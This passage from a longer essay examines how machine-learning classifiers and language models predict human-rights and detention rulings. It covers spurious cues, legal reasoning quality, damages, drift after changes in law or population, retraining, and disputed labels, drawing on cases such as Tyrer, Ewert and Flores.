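A classifier can also score well using features of a document that have no bearing on the case. Santosh and colleagues found several in a widely used set of about 11,000 European Court cases. Of the roughly 7,000 training cases, 2,600 were complaints the Court had declared inadmissible, which the dataset labelled as non-violations. The applicant's name and lawyer appear in a separate section before the facts in an admissible case, but usually in the first sentence of the facts in an inadmissible one. The facts of inadmissible cases therefore have lower paragraph numbers and nearly always contain the word "represented".

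The classifier picked up both cues. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation changed the model's verdict. The classifier's F1 on the test cases fell from 0.81 to 0.51 when Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers. But a new model trained without paragraph numbers scored 0.83. A model can therefore score well on this dataset whether or not it relies heavily on paragraph numbers.

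The team then tried to remove other cues so that the classifier would use only legally relevant information. Simple models picked out the words that best predicted the outcome, and the specialist marked the ones with no legal relevance. During training, additional networks used the main model's internal representation of a case to predict whether the marked words were present, how long the text was and which state was involved. Whenever they predicted correctly, training adjusted the main model to make the prediction harder.

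The corrections helped a little. Santosh and colleagues compared the paragraphs that most influenced the model with those the specialist considered relevant. In the test cases, the overlap was 30% for the original model and 34% after all the corrections, compared with 28% for paragraphs chosen at random. When the task was to identify which articles the Court had found violated, the overlap rose from 40% to 46%, compared with 37% at random. The samples were small, and methods for measuring what influences a neural network are unreliable. But if the measurements are even roughly right, the original classifier agreed with the Court in most cases even though the paragraphs that most influenced it matched the specialist's choices hardly more than random paragraphs would.

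Whether a state's identity misleads a classifier depends on what the classifier is for. Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately left country names in, because some states repeatedly violate particular rights and the judges know it. A forecaster should take that into account, but a judge cannot rule that a prisoner suffered degrading treatment on the grounds that his government has lost many similar cases.

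### Prediction as a substitute for judging

Pasquale and Cashwell also object to the method itself. They call this line of research a "jurisprudence of behaviorism", because it predicts a judge's outputs from inputs without a theory of how the judge decides. They argue that what matters about a judgment is its meaning, which counting phrases cannot capture. One of the topics that best predicted outcomes under Article 8 included the words "son", "result" and "russian". A court that used such a model to decide which complaints to read first might favour sons over daughters or Russians over Poles.

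Aletras and colleagues suggested using classifiers to prioritize cases in which a violation looked likely. Fikfak notes that by 2021 more than 65,000 applications were waiting at the Court. If the Court did this, a detainee whose complaint lacked the usual vocabulary could wait years longer.

Pasquale and Cashwell go too far when they suggest that with enough data about the judges' shirt buttons and breakfasts one could also reach 79% accuracy. Aletras and colleagues tested their classifier on cases it had not trained on, which makes pure coincidence a less likely explanation. But this does not protect against a cue that runs through the whole dataset, as the paragraph numbers did. Better data would not resolve the rest of the objection. A judge has to give reasons, and people can question those reasons and criticise the judge for them. Bex and Prakken similarly argue that only a legal justification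 should count with a judge.

In *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction* (2024), Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues tried to bring the models closer to what lawyers do. Their model looked up earlier cases with similar facts and took their outcomes into account. This raised its score from 0.62 to 0.68 on a strict version of F1, in which the only non-violations that count are claims that an applicant made and the Court rejected. But the model used only the facts and outcomes of the earlier cases, not the reasoning that makes a precedent matter in law. Santosh and colleagues also concede that the task is classification after the event rather than prediction, for the reasons Medvedeva's group had given.

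### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

Unlike those classifiers, language models can write a legal argument to go with the verdict. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of these arguments in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, cases under Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression. They used only judgments from April 2025 or later, because early trials had shown that models had memorized well-known older ones during training.

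For each case, GPT-5.4 received the facts and relevant national law as set out in the judgment, and a list of the precedents the Court had cited, but not the parties' arguments. It then had to write an assessment and state whether there was a violation. Under Article 10, the Court asks in turn whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last step involves weighing the interference against its purpose, which lawyers call proportionality.

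Raina and colleagues tried three prompts. One left the method to the model, another set out the four steps in an expert's words, and the third had the model work out the steps from the Court's own guide to Article 10. Three senior law students compared the answers with the Court's reasoning in 22 cases and scored how thoroughly each step had been done, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step:

| Prompt | Thoroughness | Accuracy |
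|---|---|---|
| No method given | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps from the Court's guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always answering "violation" | – | 77% |

The difference between 82% and 77% is one case. The expert's prompt produced the most thorough reasoning but did not improve accuracy. Across 60 scored answers, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct verdict was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correct answers averaged 4.27 for thoroughness, compared with 4.20 for incorrect ones.

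In one of the cases, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, the authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. Nobody disputed that this had a basis in Turkish law, so the Court dealt with lawfulness briefly. With the expert's prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness. Such a finding would have meant a violation, but the model went on to the remaining steps without concluding that there was one. It had given weight to a lower Turkish court's ruling that the Constitutional Court had since overturned.

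GPT-5.4 did worse on proportionality. The European Court accepted that someone could hide messages among the pages of loose printouts, a risk published books do not carry, and that staff could not reasonably check them all. The model missed this. Its mistake about lawfulness is easier to excuse, because the material it received omitted the fact that the parties agreed on the matter.

The model showed similar faults in other cases. It was vague where the Court was firm, relied on the findings of national courts, treated proportionality superficially and tended to answer "violation". It also cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case where the Court cited 13, although it never invented a paragraph number. Its answers nearly always included the four steps, even when the prompt did not mention them. GPT-5.4 had evidently learned the outline of the legal test in training but was weak at applying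 it.

Raina and colleagues also used three other language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) to grade the same answers. On thoroughness, chance-corrected agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. But the correlation between each model's grades and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a way of grading that differs from how humans grade, so their agreement does not prove they are right.

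These correlations call for caution because the students' scores varied little. The students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5 and were within one point of each other 87% of the time. If their finer distinctions were partly noise, no grader could have matched them closely, and a real link between good reasoning and correct verdicts would have been hard to detect. The experiment found no such link, but one may still exist.

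The accuracy figures are uncertain too. The model got 18 of 22 cases right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%, and only five of the 22 cases were non-violations. About half of all the cases were published before the model's training data ended, so it may have seen some of the judgments. Facts taken from the judgment and the Court's own list of precedents probably made the task easier as well. However, the result may understate what stronger models can do, because GPT-5.4 was not OpenAI's most capable model at the time and GPT-5.5 came out before the study was finished. The result applies to only one article and one model. Raina and colleagues plan to test several leading models and to include Article 3, which would bear directly on detention.

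Even a better score would not solve a problem they raise about explanations. GPT-5.4 produced thousands of words of internal reasoning before each answer, and OpenAI does not release that reasoning. A reader sees only the finished assessment and has no guarantee that the reasons in it led to the verdict.

### Predicting damages

Once the European Court has found a violation, it may award money for suffering and humiliation, and no formula sets the amount. Predicting the amount tests whether a model can gauge how serious the violation was, and a model can't do well on this task by always answering "violation".

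Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, assembled 14,575 judgments and trained models to predict the amount awarded. They trained the models on the older judgments and tested them on 2,897 from December 2021 to March 2026. The models received the facts from the judgment, the articles violated, details such as the country and year, and some economic statistics. The best model, which used decision trees on features extracted from each case, had an average error of €9,881. This was 10.2% less than the €11,006 average error from always guessing the median award in the training cases.

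A few very large awards dominate those averages. Half the test awards were €3,400 or less, while the mean was about €11,700. The improvement was greater for a typical case, with the median error falling from €3,200 to €2,315. The tree model also ranked awards by size moderately well. Its predictions apparently reflect, to some extent, which violations the Court regards as worse, but they are not reliable estimates of the amounts awarded. All the methods did poorly on the largest awards and on cases in which the Court awarded nothing.

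Prompted language models did worse than the tree model. Pu and colleagues tested several, including GPT-5.4, and the best, a small version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5, had an average error of about €10,800. Language models still did worse when given access to earlier awards or a legal knowledge base. Damages are an awkward test for them because they have no scale of awards to work from unless they learned one in training or receive it in the prompt, whereas the tree model had learned from more than 10,000 examples.

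The comparison is more favorable in research on criminal sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every language model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The study treats that average as a cautious stand-in for the correct sentence, which is unknown. But a program that always printed the average would have scored perfectly. The result shows that the models are moderate and consistent, which has some value where judges vary a lot, but it does not show that their sentences reflected the right considerations.

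### An AI judge on a war-crimes appeal

Every score so far counts disagreement with the judges as a mistake. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), by contrast, the judges' own behaviour was open to question. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an appeal that other researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. The material came from a real case at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Posner and Saran, 2025, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*).

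The experiment used four versions of the appeal, combining a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrait of the defendant with a lower-court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it. If a judge decides strictly by the law, the judge's ruling should depend on the precedent and not on the portrait of the defendant.

GPT-4o behaved like that strict judge. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way in the earlier experiment. But the defendant's portrayal influenced the federal judges, and precedent did not have the same effect. Posner and Saran reworded the prompts to make the model act more like the judges, with little success.

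So the model followed the law more closely than the professionals did, and therefore matched them less well. In a test like Raina's, which scores agreement with the court, that would have counted as failure. Posner and Saran leave open which was the better judge. They point out that few people would want the students as judges, and that the answer depends on long-standing disputes about what judges are for. They call the model "a formalist judge, not a human judge". According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner explained in a later lecture why language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

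The result contrasts with the weak reasoning that Raina and colleagues found in a much newer model, but the tasks were very different. The war-crimes appeal offered a precedent to follow or reject, whereas the free-expression cases required weighing a state's reasons against a person's rights, with no single precedent to settle them. Detention law contains both kinds of question. Article 3's ban is absolute and protects a man convicted of atrocities as much as anyone else, so ignoring whether a prisoner is likeable is an advantage in applying it. But a judge deciding whether treatment was degrading also has to consider how it affected the prisoner, and the experiment did not test whether GPT-4o could distinguish this from sympathy.

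## What happens when conditions, populations or the law change after training?

Researchers usually test a classifier on cases much like the ones it was trained on. In use, it would also be applied to cases that come from prisons opened later, involve detainees from other groups or depend on law that later judgments have changed. Statisticians describe such changes with three probabilities, any of which can change after training. Let *x* be the account of a case and *y* the right answer, "breach" or "no breach". P(*x*) is how often each kind of account occurs. P(*y*) is how often each answer is right; for "breach", this is the base rate. P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that each answer is right given a particular account.

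### Inputs, base rates and right answers

Suppose a classifier has learned from complaints that lawyers wrote for men in old city prisons. The government then opens a women's prison where detainees type their own complaints on a tablet. The law is the same, and the same facts would still get the same answer, but the distribution of complaints, P(*x*), has changed. The classifier may do badly because it has seen few complaints about care during pregnancy, or few with spelling mistakes. A developer can often detect this kind of change by comparing the new texts with the old ones, without knowing any of the right answers.

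The base rate of breaches, P(*y*), can change even if breaches and lawful treatment each look the same as before. The invented classifier in the opening section detected 70% of breaches and raised a false alarm in about 5.6% of the other cases. With a base rate of 10%, 58% of its alarms were right. If reforms cut the base rate to 2%, 1,000 cases contain 20 breaches, and the classifier detects 14 of them and raises 54 false alarms, so only 21% of its alarms are right.

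If the scores were reliable probabilities before the base rate changed, a formula can correct them. The developer converts a score *s* into odds, *s*/(1 − *s*), and multiplies by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1. The base-rate odds have fallen from 10/90 to 2/98, so the corrected odds are 0.18 and the corrected score is 0.16. The developer can also estimate the new base rate from the share of cases flagged, which falls from 12% to about 7%. But this works only if nothing else has changed, because fewer flagged cases could also mean that the classifier no longer detects breaches.

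A change in P(*y*|*x*) means that the same facts now have a different right answer. Suppose an inspectorate has records for 1,000 shared cells. Prisoners have less than 3 square metres each in 100 of them, between 3 and 4 in 200, and at least 4 in the remaining 700. National law sets a strict minimum of 3, which a classifier has learned perfectly. Parliament then raises the minimum to 4:

| | Minimum of 3 | Minimum of 4 |
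|---|---|---|
| Cells in breach | 100 | 300 |
| Breaches detected | 100 | 100 |
| Missed breaches | 0 | 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |

The classifier is now 80% accurate, but it misses two thirds of the breaches, and all its errors favour the prison. Comparing the new inputs with the old ones would not reveal the problem, because the cells are the same. The classifier's confidence scores would not reveal it either, because they are as high as they were before.

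With a strict minimum like this one, a programmer could replace the classifier with a calculation and update one number whenever the minimum changed. The European Court's test in *Muršić* is not that strict, and detention law often changes without anyone announcing a new figure.

### Law that is meant to change

In April 1972, police on the Isle of Man birched a 15-year-old schoolboy, Anthony Tyrer. A juvenile court had sentenced him to three strokes for assaulting an older pupil. Two policemen held him over a table while a third hit him. The birch did not cut his skin, but he was sore for about a week and a half. The European Court of Human Rights held, by six votes to one, in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978) that this was degrading punishment and breached Article 3.

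The island's Attorney-General had argued that birching did not outrage local opinion. About 31,000 of the 45,000 voters had signed a petition to keep it. The judges replied that the Convention is "a living instrument" that courts must interpret "in the light of present-day conditions". They took into account the penal policy of other European states, most of which apparently did not use corporal punishment as a sentence. England, Wales and Scotland had abolished it in 1948, and Northern Ireland in 1968.

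Under this doctrine, the right answer depends on the date as well as the facts of the case, even though the wording of Article 3 stays the same. Some of what changes the answer is outside the case file, so a classifier given only the facts of a birching cannot take into account that other countries have given up the practice. It also could have learned little from precedent in 1978, because three months before *Tyrer*, in a case about interrogation in Northern Ireland, the Court had deliberately left the meaning of "degrading punishment" open.

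The Court later made clear that it expected further changes. In *Selmouni v France* (1999), it found that French police had tortured a suspect. According to The Irish Times' *France becomes first EU state to be convicted of torture*, the judges held that officers had intentionally hurt him over several days of interrogation to obtain a confession. The Court added that it might one day count as torture some acts it had earlier placed in the lesser category of inhuman and degrading treatment, because the "increasingly high standard" in the protection of human rights requires "greater firmness" in assessing breaches.

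Reclassifying an act from degrading treatment to torture would not affect a classifier that only separates breaches from non-breaches, because Article 3 forbids both. It would cause errors in a model trained to tell torture from degrading treatment, and perhaps in one trained to predict damages. The call for greater firmness could also move the line between lawful and unlawful treatment. If that line keeps moving in the detainee's favour, an outdated classifier will miss breaches, as in the cell example, and governments would have little reason to complain about those errors.

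### How much accuracy is lost over time

Most published tests mix old and new cases at random, which hides the effect of time. *PILOT* (2024) compared a random split with a split by date, using the same standard neural network on a collection of European Court cases. With the random split, the model's F1 was 0.80 on both the training and test cases. With the split by date, it was 0.74 on the earlier cases used for training and 0.68 on the later cases used for testing. Only part of the fall from 0.80 to 0.68 looks like an effect of time, because the model also did worse on the cases it had trained on.

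Simpler classifiers that count words and phrases lost more accuracy. Trained on a mix of years, they agreed with the Court in about 77% of cases under Articles 3, 6 and 8, where guessing would give 50%. Trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, they averaged between 58% and 68%, and did worse when the gap was longer. Having fewer training cases does not explain the loss over short gaps, because an equally small sample of mixed years did almost as well as the full set. It probably explains part of the loss over a ten-year gap, for which far fewer cases were available. Every period had equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so a change in the base rate can't be the cause. The remaining explanations are changes in the kinds of cases, changes in the law, or both.

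A model with access to precedents can still become outdated. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024) tested programs that search for earlier judgments relevant to a new European Court of Human Rights case. Between 2018 and 2022, the performance of neural search programs fell more than that of plain word matching. In the first years, new cases mostly cited judgments that had been in the programs' training data, but later cases increasingly cited judgments that had not.

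#### Scores for human-rights reports

Political scientists have used the same kind of test to find out whether people's standards have changed. In *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs*, Greene, Park and Colaresi used the US State Department's yearly reports on other countries from 1978 to 2010. Human coders had used each report to score the country from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Greene and colleagues trained several kinds of word-counting model on successive ten-year periods, then used each one to score the reports for 2006 to 2010.

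They write the coders' way of turning a text *x* into a score in year *t* as *f*ₜ(*x*). The older the training reports were, the less accurate the models were on recent reports. If *f* had never changed, a model trained on reports from the 1980s should have done as well as one trained on reports from the 1990s. Models tested on other reports from their own period were right about 75% of the time throughout, so the older reports were not harder to learn from.

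Greene and colleagues found no pattern of older models being too lenient with recent reports, which would be expected if coders had simply become stricter. Several of the models were too harsh. The topics had also changed. Words about landmines, rape and displaced people became more useful for predicting scores, while words about frequency, such as "routinely", stayed about as useful as before. Park, Greene and Colaresi (2020), in *Human Rights are (Increasingly) Plural*, later found that such reports had come to contain judgments on a larger and more detailed set of rights, although their average tone had not become clearly more negative.

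The inputs changed too, so the experiment does not isolate a change in P(*y*|*x*). It also concerns scores for whole countries rather than findings about individual detainees. But it raises a problem that the cell example leaves out. If reports begin to include assessments of a new right, a classifier trained on the old categories has no label for it, and moving the classifier's threshold will not add one.

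#### Ukrainian courts in peace and war

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) used about 428,000 civil and commercial judgments from Ukraine. The models predicted from the facts of each case whether the court had granted the claim, refused it or granted it in part. The table gives the scores of one neural network, XLM-R Large, after training on each of three periods. The scores are F1 averaged over the three outcomes and multiplied by 100, and random guessing would score about 33.

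| Trained on cases from | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 (before the war) | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 (from the annexation of Crimea) | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 (full-scale invasion) | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The version trained on pre-war cases scored 27.2 points lower on cases from the full-scale invasion than on pre-war cases. The other three neural networks in the study lost between 11.2 and 20.3 points. These drops are partly due to the wartime cases being harder for every model, including those trained on them, so it is fairer to compare models on the same test cases. On cases from 2022 onwards, XLM-R Large scored 41.0 with pre-war training and 59.1 with wartime training. Across all four networks, the difference was between 13 and 18 points, which is still large. Outcomes were roughly balanced in every period,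 so a change in the base rate can explain little of this difference.

Ovcharov concludes that when a model was trained matters more than which model it is, but his results suggest that choosing a simple model based on word counts helped about as much as having up-to-date training data. When trained and tested on the same period, the simple model averaged 79.8, while the two best neural networks averaged 63 and 65. It was no more durable, though, and lost 27.9 points between the pre-war and wartime cases. Its scores may also overstate its advantage, because the neural networks could process only the beginning of each text, and Ovcharov suggests that the simple model picked up phrases that revealed the outcome.

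Models trained on wartime cases did well on pre-war ones. Ovcharov argues that this is because new laws mostly add to old ones, so recent judgments still contain the older law. That may be true of Ukrainian contract disputes, but it would not hold where a new standard replaces an old one. A classifier that had learned the minimum of 4 square metres would raise 200 false alarms if someone used it to judge the same cells under the old law.

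Judges have to apply old law to old facts, and this is difficult for language models. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) tested recent models on Korean cases in which the law had changed, and they did much worse when the old law governed the case than when the new law did. To work out which law applies, a model has to compare the dates of the act, the trial and the change in the law. Models with weaker reasoning had the most trouble. Detention complaints often raise the question of which law applies, because years can pass between the treatment and the judgment.

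One advantage of a language model over a classifier trained on labelled cases is that if Parliament raises the minimum to 4 square metres, the user can put the new figure in the prompt. But somebody has to know that the law has changed, and a gradual change like the one *Selmouni* describes has no specific date on which to rewrite the prompt. *ChronosLex* (2024), which studied ways to train legal classifiers in chronological order, makes a similar distinction, describing a court changing its case law in response to world events as more complex than a shift in keyword use.

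A classifier's explanations may not show that it is out of date. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) tested eight methods for identifying the words behind a classifier's decision, using news articles, fact-checks and customer reviews rather than legal texts. They expected the explanations to be less faithful to the model's workings on newer texts where its accuracy had dropped, but often they were not. An inspector could therefore get a faithful explanation of a decision and still not see that it is based on old law.

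### *Ewert v. Canada*

A model can also fail on people it was not built for, even if the law stays the same. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a case about this problem in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), which involved risk tools that score the detainee rather than the prison. Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to assess whether prisoners were psychopaths or likely to reoffend. Researchers had developed and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people. Results from some of the tools had counted in decisions about Ewert's security level, parole and escorted absences.

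At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people, at least to some degree. He could not say whether the difference was slight or serious, because nobody had done the necessary studies. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners, but the judge gave her evidence little weight. The judge also found that the prison service had known of the concern since 2000 and had done no research on these five tools. It had studied some other tools because of the same concern and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners.

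Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that he did not have to show this. It considered whether the service had taken reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information, and found that the service had ignored a credible doubt for years. The government had argued that statistical tools are valuable because they are objective, which the majority saw as a further reason to check them.

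Ewert's constitutional claims failed, partly because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The Court declared that the service had broken the law, but did not order it to stop using the tools. It said the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners if it wanted to keep using them. The two dissenting judges read the law as a duty to keep accurate records, which would not cover whether a test was valid.

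A compliance classifier could have the same weakness. If it learned mostly from one group of prisoners' complaints, it might miss breaches that another group describes in different words. Under *Ewert*, the authority using the tool would have to investigate that possibility, which matters because prisoners have no access to the data needed to prove that a tool is inaccurate. But this duty comes from a Canadian statute about information on offenders. It is unclear whether a Canadian court would extend it to a classifier's assessment of a prison, and other countries may have no such statute.

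### From prisons to prisoner-of-war camps

Hackett and Comninos, Red Cross detention specialists, warn against a "portability trap", a term they take from earlier work on algorithms. The trap is a developer's assumption that a tool built for one society or legal system will work in another. They expect that states may be tempted to save effort by using tools from their criminal justice systems in armed conflicts. An algorithm trained on data from one population may then give misleading results about another.

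They describe a second trap, which concerns the law. A prison may lock a convicted man in his cell for much of the day without breaking any rule. Prisoners of war are not serving a punishment, and the Third Geneva Convention gives them extensive freedom of movement inside their camp. A classifier trained on ordinary prisons and given a camp's door records might report "no breach" for confinement that the Convention forbids. P(*y*|*x*) differs between the two places on the same day, and better data about the camp's population would not correct that. The input would have to include the detainee's legal status, and the training cases would have to include prisoners of war.

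For this reason, Hackett and Comninos want states to repeat their legal review whenever they use a tool for a new purpose, in a new setting or under a different body of law. They also suggest "shadow testing", in which the tool runs on real cases but nobody sees its output until the humans have decided. Experts then compare the output with the human decisions. A shadow test would expose the error about the camp, provided the humans applied the right convention. States would have to repeat the test after every later change in the law.

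### The language of the instructions

International monitors work in many languages, and a language model's classification can depend on the language of its instructions. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine and English news reports about attacks on human-rights defenders. The models classified each text by whether it mentioned a relevant violation or attack. The texts stayed in their original languages, and only the instructions were professionally translated, into languages such as Russian, Arabic, Burmese and Lingala (spoken in the Democratic Republic of the Congo).

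The F1 scores of four models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and GPT-4.1-mini) were fairly stable across languages, with standard deviations below 0.03. Nemkova and colleagues report swings of 0.35 to 0.40 for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small models that anyone can run without paying a provider. With instructions in Lingala or Burmese, the small models wrongly flagged more than 80% of the texts without a violation. An organisation that chose one of them to save money might detect an abuse when its English-speaking office ran the search but miss it when a local office did.

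The paper concludes that stability comes from "alignment, not scale", meaning that it depends on how well a model has been trained to follow instructions, not on the model's size. The experiment does not establish this, because the unstable models were small and had also been trained to follow instructions. Size could still explain their instability.

The better models gave stable verdicts across languages but still missed many violations. Three of them missed between 28% and 35%, and GPT-4.1-mini missed about 45%, while their false-alarm rates were only 4% to 8%. A monitor who checked only whether the verdicts agreed across languages would not have noticed the missed violations. All six models are now old, and current ones may well do better. The task was also much easier than a compliance finding, since a mention of dead civilians was enough for a "yes". The evidence was always in the same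 language, so the experiment did not test how the models would handle a complaint written in Burmese.

### Retraining and the supply of labels

An outdated classifier can be trained on newer cases, and this worked in the Ukrainian study. Ovcharov trained models on the pre-war cases, then on those from 2014 to 2021, and finally on those from the full-scale invasion. The two general-purpose networks' scores on wartime cases rose by 16.5 and 19 points, to about 60, and their scores on pre-war cases did not fall. When he trained them in the reverse order, their scores on wartime cases fell by 12 to 14 points. He ran each sequence only once or twice, so the exact figures are uncertain.

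A score of 60 is about what the same networks reached when trained on wartime cases alone. Retraining therefore made up for the outdated data but did not make the models good at the task. Ovcharov also tried training a network on Swiss judgments first. This raised its scores in every period, but they still fell by about 21 points between pre-war and wartime cases, so adding cases from another country did not replace retraining.

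This retraining used 120,000 newly decided cases for each of the two later periods. Human-rights courts deliver far fewer judgments. The European Court delivered fewer than 900 in each of 2014 and 2015, and at that rate 120,000 would take more than 130 years. Fewer cases might have been enough, since the experiment did not measure the minimum needed. But judgments also arrive late. Muršić left Bjelovar Prison in 2011, and the final judgment in his case came in 2016, so even a classifier retrained on it that year would have learned from conditions at least five years old.

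Labels that predate a change in the law also cause problems. In the cell example, a programmer can change "no breach" to "breach" for the 200 cells between 3 and 4 square metres, so that the classifier doesn't train on identical cells with opposite labels. For a standard such as "degrading", nobody has a list of the past judgments that would come out differently today. Keeping all the past judgments teaches the classifier some outdated law, while discarding those from before a certain year leaves few examples.

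More fundamentally, retraining depends on the people whom the classifier might replace. Suppose the inspectorate dismisses its inspectors after the classifier's perfect first year and uses the classifier's own verdicts as labels from then on. When the minimum rises to 4 square metres, the classifier still labels the 200 cells "no breach", and those labels go into the new training set. Retraining therefore changes nothing, and a test against the same labels would show 100% accuracy when the true figure is 80%.

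The same thing can happen on a smaller scale if the inspectors keep their jobs but visit only the cells that the classifier flags. They would confirm the 100 breaches it detects and never see the other 200. Appeals would reveal some of those, but only for prisoners who can complain.

An inspectorate needs far fewer human decisions to discover that something is wrong than to retrain the classifier, which partly answers this objection. Suppose the classifier clears 900 cells, of which 200 are now in breach. If inspectors visit 50 of the 900 at random, they should find about 11 breaches, and the chance that they find none is less than one in 200,000. A small error is harder to catch. If only nine cells were in breach, 50 visits would miss all of them about 60% of the time. A small number of random visits can therefore reveal errors caused by a large change in the law, as long as the inspectors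 apply the current law themselves and do not copy the classifier's verdict.

Random checks work less well when the law changes through a single unusual case. Island courts had only four birchings to review in 1972 and none in 1973, so a random sample of punishments could easily have missed them all. Even if an inspector had found one, no court had yet ruled that it was unlawful. For the law to change, someone had to argue that the accepted view was wrong, and judges had to be willing to consider the argument.

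Tyrer's case nearly ended before it reached the Court. In January 1976, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints first, learned that he wanted to withdraw his. It refused to drop the case because it considered that the complaint raised general questions about how states observe the Convention. A program that sorted complaints by their resemblance to earlier successful ones would have given the Commission little reason to keep it.

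## Can a contested norm be turned into training labels?

Labels can go out of date, but they can also be open to dispute when they are written. A typical dataset allows only one answer per case and legal article. If lawyers disagree about what the article requires, the developer has to choose whose reading to record, as of what date, and which side to follow when the judges were divided. Developers usually record the majority's answer in the final judgment, which leaves out the other readings, the dissents and the reasons.

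For *Muršić*, the Article 3 label is "breach", which leaves out the judges' ten-to-seven split over the shorter periods.

### Soap, toothbrushes and sleep

A long-running American case shows why the choice matters. It began in 1985 as a lawsuit over Jenny Flores, a 15-year-old Salvadoran refugee whom federal immigration officers had detained, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The government settled in 1997, promising to hold children in immigration custody "in facilities that are safe and sanitary" and to treat them with "special concern for their particular vulnerability as minors" (quoted in LexisNexis' *CA9 Upholds Flores*, 2019). The settlement became part of a court order, so a judge can enforce it.

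In 2017 Judge Dolly Gee found that the government had broken the settlement. SFBay, a local news site, reports that children had slept on concrete floors under aluminium blankets, in cold, noisy places where the lights stayed on, without soap, showers or toothbrushes. The government appealed, arguing that the settlement did not mention soap, towels, dry clothing or even sleep, so not providing them should not count as a violation, as The Texas Tribune (2019) reported. It said Gee had added new terms to an agreement that both sides had negotiated. The argument concerned only shorter stays in custody, according to PBS NewsHour's *Soap, sleep essential to migrant kids’ safety, according to panel of judges* (2019).

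Each side would have labelled the same facts differently:

| Facts | Government's reading | Courts' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Children have no soap or toothbrushes | No breach | Breach |
| Children cannot sleep because of the cold, the noise and the lights | No breach | Breach |

In August 2019 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously sided with Gee. They called the government's reading "cramped" and "untenable", according to BuzzFeed News' *An Appeals Court Ruled That, Yes, Sleep And Soap Count*. In a passage quoted by the radio station WVBR, they held that Gee's findings reflected a "commonsense understanding" of the words, and that she was right not to let the government decide whether to provide such things.

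Formally, however, the court dismissed the appeal. It had no power to hear it because Gee had interpreted the settlement without changing it, Courthouse News Service reported. A program that collected the outcomes of appeals would record only "dismissed" and leave out what the judges had decided about soap, so someone has to read the judgment to label the case correctly.

Even the correct label, "breach", does not record that the judges relied on the vulnerability of children, or that the settlement covers only children. A classifier that learned to associate missing soap with a breach might give the same answer for adults, whose treatment depends on other law. The label also does not specify how long a child can go without soap before the conditions become unlawful, which was part of what the government disputed.

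The government has also tried to replace the settlement's text with regulations. The settlement provides that it ends once the government publishes final regulations that implement it. The government issued regulations in 2019, but Gee refused to end the settlement, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her refusal in 2020. She refused again in August 2025, finding that the government had not shown that its regulations met the settlement's requirements on prompt release and the licensing of family detention centres, according to LAist. In June 2026, the three Ninth Circuit judges hearing the government's appeal indicated that the government lacked justification for ending the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bid to Undo Child Detention Pact Gets Brisk Court Response* (2026).

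The settlement was still in force that August, when Gee appointed a special master and an independent monitor to check compliance (US District Court for the Central District of California, *Order re Appointment of Special Master and Independent Monitor*, 2026). Average stays at a detention centre in Dilley, Texas, had exceeded 20 days for five months in a row, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Federal judge orders outside oversight of migrant child detention at Texas facilities*. Soap was apparently still an issue, as a list of press coverage kept by the Center for Human Rights and Constitutional Law includes a headline about the judge citing "Missing Soap".

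### When two states may differ

In *Flores*, the court adopted one reading, but under parts of the European Convention, two states can treat prisoners differently and both comply. This is because the European Court leaves states some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation. The margin is wider where European countries disagree about a question and narrower where the right is especially important to the individual.

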